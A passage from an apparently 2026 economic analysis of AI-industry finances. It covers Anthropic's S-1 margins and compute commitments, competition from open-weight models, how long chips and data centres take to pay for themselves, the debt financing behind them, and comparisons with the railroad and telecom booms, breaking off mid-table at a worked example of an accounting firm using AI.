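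The third quarter's costs also include a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for shares that Anthropic gives to charity to match employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic's own adjusted figure leaves out both this charge and the shares it gives employees as pay. On that measure, its margin fell from 19 to 15 percent of revenue, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

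Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that supplying customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of the year. Revenue was $16.3 billion, so the gross margin was about 85 percent, the figure in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Kahn also says computing for research cost $9.7 billion. But VentureBeat's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026) puts the cost of all Anthropic's compute in those six months at $8.95 billion, so the $9.7 billion probably includes researchers' pay and other research costs.

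If so, Anthropic earned $13.9 billion of gross profit in the half-year and had $4.2 billion left after research. Its other costs were about $4.9 billion, which led to the half-year's operating loss of $0.7 billion.

The 85 percent gross margin depends on which costs count as direct costs of supply. VentureBeat lists another $3.2 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the company doesn't disclose how much it pays them. If the whole $3.2 billion were a direct cost of supply, the gross margin would be 66 percent, and gross profit would still exceed research spending by about $1 billion.

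This result is much stronger than Amodei's argument requires, since gross profit covered research on future models as well as current ones. But it comes from only six months, in which revenue grew faster than anyone could add compute.

### Why the accounts show a loss of $80.7 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the same six months was $80.7 billion. About $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) and similar instruments. VentureBeat found another $8.7 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments.

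Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each, and an investor lends it $1 billion to be repaid with 10 million shares. If the share price rises to $500 before the company repays the loan, it owes shares worth $5 billion. Accounting rules treat the $4 billion increase as a loss, although the company has paid out no cash. Once the investor receives the shares, the company no longer owes the debt and stops recording these losses.

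The other shareholders do bear a cost. If the company had waited, it could have raised the same $1 billion by selling 2 million shares at $500, and those shareholders would now own more of the company. But the size of the loss reflects how much investors' opinion of Anthropic improved, and is unrelated to whether its models make money. By the end of September the net loss had grown to $104.0 billion, while the operating loss for the nine months was $1.3 billion and the company earned $2.4 billion in interest on its cash.

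Cash flow is a more useful measure. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half, and it had about $3.45 billion left after spending $482 million on equipment and other assets. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used only about $10 billion. At the first half's rate, it could replace that in about a year and a half. However, part of the inflow came from the timing of receipts and bills, and Anthropic has agreed to spend far more than it has so far.

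### How much compute Anthropic has agreed to buy

Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that the October filing left the total of the compute commitments blank. Readers therefore added up the individual contracts and reached different totals.

Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion and reported that Anthropic couldn't cancel 70 percent of that amount, or $441 billion. Mowshowitz put all the commitments, cancellable or not, at roughly $800 billion. That is about $170 billion more than Tully's seven contracts, so it must include contracts or payments that Tully's list leaves out. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud services, and up to $750 billion with chip leases included.

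Anthropic's November amendment to its S-1 supplied the previously blank total for its commitments, $895.4 billion, which includes contracts signed after September. About $213.8 billion of that is conditional or falls under contracts that Anthropic has a right to end, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports.

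| What the total covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| The part of seven contracts that Anthropic can't cancel (Tully) | $441 billion |
| All seven contracts (Tully) | $630 billion |
| Rough total in October (Mowshowitz) | $800 billion |
| Total in the November amendment | $895 billion |
| The same total without conditional and terminable contracts | $682 billion |
| November total plus the estimated further payments | $1,045–1,070 billion |

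The $441 billion therefore understates what Anthropic must pay whatever happens. Based on the November figures, that amount is closer to $682 billion.

Anthropic used to buy cloud services and record the cost as the capacity became available. It now increasingly leases the equipment itself, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. It accounts for such leases much like purchases of equipment, spreading their cost over time. If part of each payment counts as interest, that part will not be deducted in calculating operating profit, and future margins will look better than if Anthropic had bought the same capacity as a cloud service.

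### The revenue needed to pay for it

Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion of these obligations in the 12 months after September 2026. Its other costs in the third quarter, excluding the charge for donated shares, were equivalent to about $23 billion a year. If they stayed at that level, Anthropic would need revenue of about $93 billion to cover both. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by about 13 percent a quarter. This growth looks achievable, because revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter.

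The following years are harder. Anthropic expects nearly half of the $895 billion to fall before the end of 2030. After the first year's payments, that leaves roughly $115 billion a year from October 2027 to December 2030. The revenue this requires depends on how much of each dollar of sales goes on compute:

| Compute as a share of revenue | Yearly revenue needed for all commitments | Without conditional and terminable contracts |
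|---|---|---|
| 70% | $164 billion | $125 billion |
| 58% (third quarter of 2026) | $198 billion | $151 billion |
| 48% (second quarter of 2026) | $240 billion | $182 billion |

The last column assumes that the conditional and terminable contracts are spread evenly over the years. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, also concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

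Anthropic would have to increase its revenue by about 50 percent a year to average $198 billion in those years. Its revenue grew by roughly that much in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but few companies of its size have sustained that annual rate for several years. Williams thinks demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may be close to saturation.

Anthropic's compute bill is fixed, so the company faces the risk Amodei describes of overestimating demand. If it owed $115 billion for compute in a year and had $60 billion of other costs, a 20 percent drop in revenue from $200 billion would turn a profit of $25 billion into a loss of $15 billion. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline that has to pay for its leased planes whether or not it fills the seats.

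Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has to pay out. About 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from usage-based charges, and many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic hadn't yet delivered, which is about a sixth of what it has to pay out in a single year.

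Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its November share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together these would pay for about two years of compute at $115 billion a year. This reserve makes a sudden failure like Jay Cooke's much less likely, but shareholders would lose that money if the compute didn't earn it back.

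Buyers of Anthropic's shares need the company to do more than cover its costs. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed just above $97 on the first day of trading, 17 percent more than investors had paid in the share sale. Before the sale, Tully reported that the whole company was expected to be worth $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. At $2 trillion, a price of 20 times earnings would require $100 billion of profit a year. To earn that at a 20 percent profit margin, Anthropic would need $500 billion of annual revenue, more than seven times its third-quarter rate.

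### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, almost three times Anthropic's, but Anthropic took in more than $13.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has also grown, and Mowshowitz thinks it did better than Anthropic in that quarter.

The two companies differ more in their use of cash. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* cited a projection from early 2026 that OpenAI would use up $14 billion of cash that year, up from $8 billion to $9 billion in 2025. A projection made so early in the year may turn out to be far off, as any forecast of Anthropic's revenue would have been.

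Axios puts Anthropic's gross margin in 2025 at about 40 percent, compared with OpenAI's reported 33 percent. Anthropic's margin then roughly doubled within a year, if the earlier and later figures use the same definition. OpenAI bears the cost of its free users, and some of its business customers use cheaper plans. In February 2026, 28 percent of what companies spent on OpenAI's chat products went to personal subscriptions instead of the more profitable business plans, according to data from Ramp, which tracks business expenses.

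Axios wrote that AI companies effectively lose money on every complex question a user asks. This can't have been true of Anthropic as a whole in the first half of 2026, because its revenue was almost seven times the cost of serving its customers. It may well be true of heavy users who pay a fixed monthly fee.

### The price of old abilities and the price of the best model

AI companies charge most business customers by the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model processes. Axios reports that the average price of a token has fallen, partly because running models has become much more efficient, while companies' total spending on AI has risen.

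The average combines the price of a fixed level of ability with the price of the best model available. Suppose a developer's best model costs $10 per million tokens. A year later, a smaller model can do the same work for $1, and the developer's new best model costs $10. The price of last year's ability has fallen by 90 percent, but a customer who always buys the best model still pays $10 per million tokens. If the new model uses three times as many tokens per task because it works through problems at greater length, that customer's bill per task triples.

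Anthropic's prices fell by roughly 3.4 percent between the second and third quarters, based on figures in its amendment. At that rate, they would fall by about 13 percent over a year. Nolan reports that price cuts on new versions of its models and discounts in customers' contracts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, which is 3.4 percent of the roughly $17.6 billion that third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been.

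The price of a fixed level of ability must have fallen faster, because the new versions scored higher on Anthropic's own index of ability. It is hard to tell from the accounts how much faster. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic doesn't publish the number of tokens it processes or its revenue and cost per token. They want regulators to require such figures, as regulators already do for barrels of oil.

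The faster prices fall, the more work Anthropic has to sell to reach a given revenue. To grow revenue by 50 percent in a year, it has to sell about 70 percent more work if prices fall by 13 percent, and three times as much if they fall by half.

### How open-weight models limit prices

A hosting company can download an open-weight model and sell access to it without paying for the research behind it. At a gross margin of 85 percent, a developer spends 15 cents to supply each dollar of sales. A host with an equally good model and the same running costs could charge 20 cents for what the developer sells for a dollar and still make a profit. The high margin that pays for a developer's research therefore also makes a cheap substitute attractive.

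The best model can still command a higher price if it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a company uses AI for programming tasks, and each failure costs it $50 in employees' time. The best model fails on 10 percent of tasks, so its failures cost an average of $5 a task. An open-weight model costs 20 cents a task but fails more often:

| Failure rate of the open-weight model | Its cost per task, with failures | Most that the best model can charge per task |
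|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10.20 | $5.20 |
| 12% | $6.20 | $1.20 |
| 10% | $5.20 | $0.20 |

The time lag between open-weight models and the best models matters because it largely determines the difference in their failure rates. Even if the lag stays constant, it can become less valuable to the developers of the best models, because once both kinds of model can do a task reliably, no further improvement in the best ones justifies a higher price for that task.

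Customers can use different models for different tasks. A company might spend $100,000 a year with a leading developer, 70 percent of it on routine work. If it moves that work to a model at a fifth of the price, its total bill falls to $44,000 and the leading developer loses $70,000 of revenue. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, which an American firm can run on its own servers or rent from a host without using the original developer's services.

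### Why developers' margins may shrink

Most of Anthropic's customers can leave more easily than IBM's could, because many tasks for an AI model consist of instructions in ordinary language that another model can also follow. Anthropic makes much of its revenue through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so each has some power to demand discounts.

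The third quarter offers some evidence that demand depends on a model's quality compared with its rivals. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth partly to customers' dislike of several of its Opus models at a time when OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. He also mentions customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data and claims that business use is weak in the summer. These causes are hard to separate, and revenue still rose by almost half, so customers who bought more greatly outweighed any who left.

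Investors' money also lets AI developers sell cheaply to win customers. OpenAI and Anthropic received 74 percent of all venture capital in February 2026. Axios expects the developers to raise prices once they have public shareholders who want profits, as Uber did after years of cheap rides. But a developer can raise prices only if customers have no good alternative, and each developer has a reason to cut prices because it must pay for compute it has already ordered. American railroads with parallel lines were in the same position when they had to pay interest on those lines.

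### Why margins may hold up

Compute is scarce for now. Anthropic has asked cloud providers for more than they would supply, and the premium it paid for short-term capacity confirms the shortage. A rival without spare compute can't take many of Anthropic's customers, however low its prices. But the owners of the scarce chips and data centres collect part of the resulting profit, as Anthropic's third-quarter loss showed. Anthropic's protection from rivals should also fade as new capacity opens, including the capacity Anthropic has ordered. That capacity could still help Anthropic's margin if it replaces expensive short-term compute before prices to customers fall.

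Customers may also become harder for competitors to win as they build AI into their work. By September 2026, 11,900 customers were each spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from 950 a year earlier, and about 250 were spending at least $10 million. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier, including those who had since left, were together spending about nine times as much. This growth shows that customers find the models useful, but it does not show that they would find it hard to switch.

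Contracts are a better sign that customers will stay with a developer. Anthropic is offering lower prices to companies that commit to minimum spending over several years and can't cancel. These agreements make its revenue more secure but reduce its profit margin. Anthropic also hopes that its models will carry out assignments lasting weeks. A customer that has given such a model access to its files and systems, and learned how far to trust it, would have more to redo if it changed developers.

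Demand for the best model probably explains more of the present margin. In the programming example, a customer would rationally pay $5.20 for a task that another model does for 20 cents, because mistakes cost so much more than tokens. Such customers protect the margin of whichever developer has the best model at the time. Anthropic's compute contracts last for many years, and no developer is certain to lead for that long. New products in the late twentieth century had an average head start of 3.4 years, and even that would be very long for an AI model.

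AI that speeds up research could extend a developer's lead. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have Anthropic's models improve their successors, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic said it might soon reach what its safety policy calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. On 10 November it said it had reached that point, based on what it expected from future models.

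Faster research helps a developer's margin only if its rivals speed up less. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its closest rival. If it doubles its pace and the rival doesn't, after a year it will be 18 months ahead at the rival's pace. If both double their pace, the rival will reach the developer's present level in three months instead of six. Each model then has half as long to earn back its cost, so the developer is worse off unless the research cost per model also falls by at least half.

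## Whether data centres and chips pay for themselves in time

A model may lead for only a few months, but the chips that run it can usually run its successor too. The owner of a data centre therefore has years to recover its cost. Chips make up most of that cost, though, and the owner has to recover what they cost before better ones make them obsolete.

### How asset life sets the revenue required

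Suppose an investor wants a return of 10 percent a year and pays $100 for an asset that earns the same amount every year until it becomes worthless. If the asset lasts *n* years, the yearly income it needs, after running costs, is:

required income = 100 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^(−*n*))

To earn 10% a year, a $100 asset that lasts five years has to bring in about $26 a year. In the first year, $10 of that is the return and $16 pays back part of the outlay. A $100 asset that lasts 40 years needs to bring in only about $10 a year, nearly all of it return at first, because the owner has much longer to recover the outlay.

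| Asset | Life | Yearly income needed per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, if they date quickly | 3 years | $40 |
| AI chips, middle case | 5 years | $26 |
| AI chips, if they date slowly | 8 years | $19 |
| Railroad track | 10 years | $16 |
| Locomotives and cars | 20 years | $12 |
| Data centre building | 20 years | $12 |
| Power connection | 40 years | $10 |
| Railroad structures | 50 years | $10 |

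The service lives for railroads are Mercer's estimates for American lines, and the other service lives are assumptions. Parts of railroads wore out too, but even the track lasted longer than most people expect an AI chip to last.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus, which draws as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, costs about $8.2 billion. Two-thirds of that goes on chips and other computing equipment:

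| Part of the campus | Cost | Assumed life | Yearly income needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other equipment | $5.6 billion | 5 years | $1.48 billion |
| Building | $2.2 billion | 20 years | $0.26 billion |
| Power connection | $0.4 billion | 40 years | $0.04 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | | $1.78 billion |

The campus would need only $0.84 billion a year if everything on it lasted 40 years, but $2.55 billion a year if the chips lasted three years instead of five.

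These figures assume a steady income. If the income from a chip drops by 20 percent a year as better ones arrive, each $100 spent on it has to bring in $38 in the first of its five years, because it will bring in only $15 in the last.

### How long AI chips stay profitable

Investors disagree about whether chips will remain useful for three, five or eight years. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the large cloud companies of overestimating how long their chips would last. He argued that chipmakers bring out new designs every two to three years, and estimated that the companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

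The companies don't agree on how long servers remain useful. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. At the same time, Meta lengthened the life of its own to five and a half years and expected the change to reduce that year's depreciation by $2.9 billion. Wachter and Wachter (2026) assume four years in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*.

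A chip's accounting life, the number of years over which a company spreads its cost, affects reported profit but not the cash the chip earns. A company that buys $100 billion of chips deducts $16.7 billion a year if it spreads the cost over six years, and $33.3 billion a year if it spreads it over three. The longer life therefore makes reported profit $16.7 billion a year higher for the first three years. If the chips then turn out to be worthless, the company has to write off the remaining $50 billion at once.

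Rental prices are better evidence, but they are mixed. An hour on Nvidia's H100 chip cost as much as $8 during the shortage of 2023 and between $2 and $3 by 2025. A fall from $8 to $2.50 in two years is 44 percent a year, fast enough to ruin anyone who had counted on charging $8. Few customers paid that much for long, though. In November 2025 the data-centre company CoreWeave said that a customer had renewed a large H100 contract at a price within 5 percent of the original. Anthropic's expensive short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 suggests that the shortage had not ended.

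An old chip is worth running as long as it rents for more than its electricity and upkeep cost, which can be many years when chips are scarce. But a shortage of power shortens that period, because each old chip takes electricity that a better one could use.

Suppose an old chip earns $4,000 a year after running costs. A new one costs $40,000, uses the same power and would earn $16,000 a year on the same basis. At a five-year life and a 10 percent return, the new chip has to earn $10,550 a year to repay its cost, which leaves $5,450, more than the old chip earns. An owner with no spare power should therefore replace the old chip even though it still makes money, while an owner with spare power would run both.

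How long chips last therefore depends partly on whether chips or electricity are harder to get. Van Nieuwerburgh considers electricity the main constraint in many places. He also warns that lending against chips is riskier than lending against aircraft, which hold their value longer.

### AI and railroad spending as shares of GDP

Wachter and Wachter calculate that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. In June 2026 they estimated that year's total at $755 billion, based mostly on the companies' own forecasts. Amazon alone planned to spend $200 billion. They also estimated $1.09 trillion for 2027, although none of the five had issued a forecast for that year. Van Nieuwerburgh expected more than $800 billion in 2026 when he revised his paper in September.

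Estimates of AI investment range from under 1 percent of GDP to more than 3 percent. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, found that AI accounted for about 0.8 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), give about 1 percent for mid-2025. Data centres made up half of that, and the rest was mostly factories for chips and other electronics.

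| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz | Early 2026 | AI data centres in the US | 0.8% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Mid-2025 | US data centres and electronics factories | 1% |
| Wachter and Wachter | 2025 | Five companies' spending worldwide | 1.2% |
| Wachter and Wachter | 2026, forecast | Five companies' spending worldwide | 2.4% |
| Wachter and Wachter | 2027, estimate | Five companies' spending worldwide | 3.4% |
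| Van Nieuwerburgh, March draft | 2025–2032, forecast | US data centres, equipment and power | 2.8% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September draft | 2025–2032, forecast | US data centres, equipment and power | 3.6% |

Estimates of AI spending depend most on the year they cover, because spending has been roughly doubling annually. They also depend on whether they cover the whole world or only the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites projections for 2026 of more than $1 trillion worldwide and close to $600 billion in the United States. Those amounts are about 3.2 and 1.9 percent of American GDP, which is about $31.5 trillion.

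The estimates also define AI spending differently. Wachter and Wachter count everything the five companies build, including Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI, which published Juniewicz's estimate, counts only computer purchases above the 2015 to 2022 trend, so it misses AI chips that a company buys in place of ordinary computers.

News reports of the comparison with railroads also disagree. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, puts investment at 3.22 percent of GDP for AI and 2.24 percent for railroads, and attributes the comparison to Brookings, the research institute that published Van Nieuwerburgh's paper. But the paper's conference draft of 4 September gives 3.63 percent for AI. Total AI investment is $9 trillion in Tiarsmith's article and $10.3 trillion in the draft. Dividing each total by its percentage gives almost the same GDP, about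 $280 trillion over eight years, so the 3.22 percent probably comes from another version of the same forecast that includes less construction.

The railroad figure has changed less. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft put railroad investment at 2.4 percent of GDP from 1865 to 1890. The 2.24 percent figure covers 1870 to 1890, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). The article also reports Van Nieuwerburgh's cautions that the historical figures were calculated on different bases and that the railroad figure leaves out locomotives and other rolling stock.

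Leaving locomotives out of the railroad figure could reverse the comparison, because the AI figure includes chips, which are to a data centre roughly what locomotives are to a railroad. Without computing equipment, the 3.63 percent falls to a little under 1.2 percent for buildings and power connections, about half of what the railroads spent on their lines. British railway construction, at 6.7 percent of GDP in 1847, was larger than either.

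Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.63 percent is also mostly a forecast. AI investment was well below that level in 2025 and 2026, so to reach it, investment would have to average more than 4 percent of GDP over the next six years. He does allow for cancellations, assuming that 227 of about 527 gigawatts of planned capacity will never open.

### Revenue from the data centres in service

The broker XTB compares about $760 billion of hyperscaler spending in 2026 with $80 billion to $150 billion of revenue from AI products. The spending could earn more than this over time, because much of it is for data centres that haven't opened, and all of it is for equipment that will earn revenue for several years. At the ratio in the campus example, $760 billion of data centres would need to earn about $165 billion a year after running costs. That is still more than XTB's revenue estimate, and it would cover only the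 data centres built in one year.

Warren and Gildea make a more suitable comparison, between AI infrastructure revenue and the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. In November 2026 they estimated that the revenue equals 143 percent of that cost. They add that past busts came after companies built ahead of demand from paying customers, and that AI companies haven't yet done this.

Their article gives neither the asset life nor the cost of capital behind the yearly cost, and both could change the conclusion. The table assumes that the 143 percent is correct for data centres like the campus above, with chips that last five years and investors who want 10 percent. It then keeps revenue the same and changes the life of the chips:

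| Chip life | Share of yearly cost that revenue covers |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 100% |
| 4 years | 123% |
| 5 years | 143% |
| 6 years | 160% |
| 8 years | 188% |

If Burry is right about chips, the surplus disappears. The table leaves out electricity and staff, which would make the differences somewhat smaller.

Whether "yearly cost" includes the cost of capital has a similar effect. If it means only depreciation, the campus costs $1.24 billion a year, and 143 percent of that is $1.77 billion, almost exactly the income it needs to return 10 percent. The same ratio could therefore describe a large surplus or an investment that just breaks even.

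A data centre's revenue may be rent from an AI developer, and a developer that loses money pays part of that rent with its investors' cash. The data centre's owner still receives that money, but will lose it if the investors stop funding the developer. The 143 percent is also an average, so some owners may be earning much less than their costs.

Counting only data centres in service omits money tied up in construction. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue must grow by 64 percent a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. Two years of such growth would multiply revenue by 2.7. Revenue is now 143 percent of yearly cost, so the estimate implies that yearly cost will rise to about 3.8 times its present level.

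Recent growth in cloud computing suggests that yearly growth of 64 percent is possible but far from certain. The venture capitalist Tunguz reports yearly growth of 37 percent at Amazon's cloud business, 43 percent at Microsoft's and 82 percent at Google's. If AI infrastructure revenue grew at Amazon's rate for two years, it would cover about 70 percent of the cost, compared with 76 percent at Microsoft's rate and 123 percent at Google's. AI revenue has probably grown faster than these cloud businesses as a whole, because they include older services such as data storage.

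If demand falls short, companies can also reduce the cost by cancelling orders for chips that suppliers haven't delivered, though a half-finished building is harder to abandon. Cancellation would protect the data centre's owner by moving the loss to chipmakers, whose investors are counting on those orders.

The revenue needed in later years is much larger. Van Nieuwerburgh expects 183 gigawatts of data-centre capacity to open by 2032. At $1.78 billion per 200 megawatts, that capacity would need to bring in $1.6 trillion a year after running costs, or about 5 percent of present American GDP. The asset manager PIMCO calculates that 4.9 billion people paying $20 a month would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year. That many subscriptions are hard to imagine, so most of the money would have to come from businesses.

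### Why idle chips are worse than idle fibre

The telecommunications companies of the late 1990s are the standard warning. *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026), part of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, reports that listed American companies increased their yearly capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. They did so partly because they believed a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In 2002 only 2.7 percent of fibre-optic lines were in use. The industry had about $1 trillion of debt, and 23 companies went bankrupt.

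The 2.7 percent figure overstates the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than the fibre inside it, so it made sense for companies to lay many spare strands at once. Nobody buys spare AI chips on that scale, because the chips are the expensive part. AI companies in 2026 are also short of capacity, whereas most of the fibre had never carried a paying customer's data.

If a glut of AI capacity developed, it would hurt its owners more than the glut of fibre did. Fibre stays usable for decades, so whoever bought it from a bankrupt company could wait for demand to catch up. Suppose an asset costs $100 and stands idle for its first two years. If it lasts 40 years, the income it needs in each remaining year to return 10% annually rises from about $10 to $12. If it lasts five years, that income rises from $26 to $49, and by then a chip is competing with newer ones.

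The buildings and power connections would keep more of their value, and a later owner could fill them with new chips. But they make up only a third of the cost, and new chips may not fit without expensive changes. A rack of ordinary servers used 5 to 10 kilowatts and needed only air cooling. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that a rack of current AI chips can draw well over 100 kilowatts and often needs liquid cooling.

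### From cash to debt

The hyperscalers began to rely more on debt in late 2025, when their capital spending started to exceed operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before spending on equipment. They raised more than $100 billion of new debt, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS describe how AI-related companies are borrowing more through private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. These funds had lent them over $200 billion by the start of 2026, almost 8 percent of all private credit, compared with almost nothing a decade earlier. The economists think the amount could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

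Aldasoro and colleagues also point to a disagreement between lenders and shareholders. Interest rates on private loans to AI-related companies average 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 for loans to other companies. Lenders therefore seem to regard AI companies as about as risky as other borrowers, while share prices imply exceptional profits. The researchers conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits.

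Another possible explanation is that lenders care only about the chance of failure, whereas shareholders may pay a high price for a small chance of enormous profit, even in a company no safer than average. And the private-credit figures cover many smaller cloud and data companies, whose shares may be priced quite differently from Microsoft's.

Meta's Hyperion data centre shows how the new debt works. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost at around $30 billion for two gigawatts, which is close to his estimate for buildings and power alone, so the figure probably excludes chips. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture borrowed $27 billion, roughly 90 percent of the project's value, at 6.58 percent interest.

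Meta will rent the whole site from 2029 under five leases of four years each, and it can leave when any lease ends. If it does, the owners will offer the property for sale, and Meta must make up any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum. For example, if the guarantee stood at $20 billion when Meta left and a buyer paid only $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. The guarantee protects the lenders if the building becomes outdated, as long as Meta can pay.

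Meta pays for this flexibility through an interest rate at least one percentage point above what Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it would have paid on its own bonds, which adds more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. In return, neither the future rent nor the guarantee appears as a debt in Meta's accounts. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's estimate that the hyperscalers have $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion does not appear on their balance sheets.

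Unlike Jay Cooke's depositors in 1873, most of these lenders can't suddenly demand their money back. Hyperion's bonds run until 2049, and most private-credit funds lock in their investors for years. But when debt funds 90 percent of a project, a fall of just over 10 percent in the project's value wipes out the owners' stake.

The risk of outdated chips still falls mainly on shareholders. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, hyperscalers spend much of their own money on computing equipment, while lenders often provide 70 to 80 percent of the cost of buildings and power. This division makes sense because a 20-year loan suits an asset that lasts 20 years. But companies are starting to borrow against the chips as well, and those loans are safe only if the borrower repays them before the chips lose their value.

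### What the spending implies about expected productivity

Wachter and Wachter reason that if hyperscalers are trying to make money, they must expect AI to become productive enough to justify what they build. They use the companies' spending to calculate how much more productive AI has to become.

They start from the $155 billion that the five companies spent in 2022, and assume it only replaced worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies owned about $620 billion of it. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity, so if productivity rises 2.69-fold, the companies should own about $1,670 billion. They would have to spend roughly $1,200 billion in the first year to reach that level, including replacements, and about $417 billion in each of the next three to maintain it. The total, about $2,450 billion, matches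 the companies' actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027.

The figure of 2.7 is therefore an estimate of how much more productive AI capital has to become for this investment to break even. It applies to the AI sector, not the whole economy. Such an increase would by itself add about 5 percentage points to American GDP growth between 2026 and 2030.

Wachter and Wachter also give scenarios in which the extra growth reaches 58 points. These scenarios assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so the high scenarios are much weaker evidence than the 2.7 figure.

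This result also depends on how long the equipment lasts. The same method gives a 3.0-fold increase with a three-year life and a 2.3-fold increase with a six-year life. Companies that have to replace their chips sooner need a larger improvement to justify buying them.

But companies can be wrong. The telecommunications companies of 1999 would have passed the same test, since their spending also implied a large increase in expected productivity. Wachter and Wachter accept that their method shows what managers believe, not whether they are right. They also note that cautious managers, or firms trying to protect a monopoly, may invest less than the technology justifies.

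Companies may also spend heavily on AI to protect the profits they already have. Suppose a firm earns $60 billion a year in profit from its search engine and fears that a rival's AI will halve that. Spending $150 billion to prevent the loss would save $30 billion a year, a good investment even if it brings in no new revenue. If the rival does the same to protect its own business, the two spend $300 billion to keep the profits they already had. British railways built many weak branch lines in the 1840s for a similar reason, to protect their existing business from rivals.

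*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models this kind of contest. When most of the revenue will go to the winner, each firm commits more capital than the technology is worth to society. With data from company accounts and AI deals, the model puts total investment at around 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times if lower prices attract few extra customers.

Wachter and Wachter reply to the race argument by repeating their calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The required increase still ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. But this addresses only the worry that several companies are counting on the same customers. The calculation would give the same high figure for a company that was spending to defend its existing profits.

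Combining the two models gives a rough idea of how much the objection could matter. If the efficient amount of spending from 2024 to 2027 is two-thirds of the expected total, the productivity increase that would justify it drops from 2.7-fold to about 1.9-fold. If it is one-third, the increase drops to about 1.2-fold.

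## What firms that use AI have gained so far

Businesses would have to supply most of the revenue that the new data centres need, and they will keep paying only if AI is worth more to them than it costs. Many employees say AI saves them time, but far fewer executives report that it has raised their firm's output or profit.

### Time saved, output and profit

Saved time raises a firm's output only if employees use it to produce more, and extra output raises profit only if customers pay more for it than it costs to make. Suppose an accounting firm prepares 1,000 tax returns a year at $1,200 each and has costs of $1 million. It then spends $30,000 a year on AI tools that let its staff prepare 10 percent more returns in the same hours:

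| | Returns | Price | Revenue | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | $1,200 | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Time saved, output unchanged | 1,000 | $1,200 | $1,200,000 | $1,030,000 | $170,000 |
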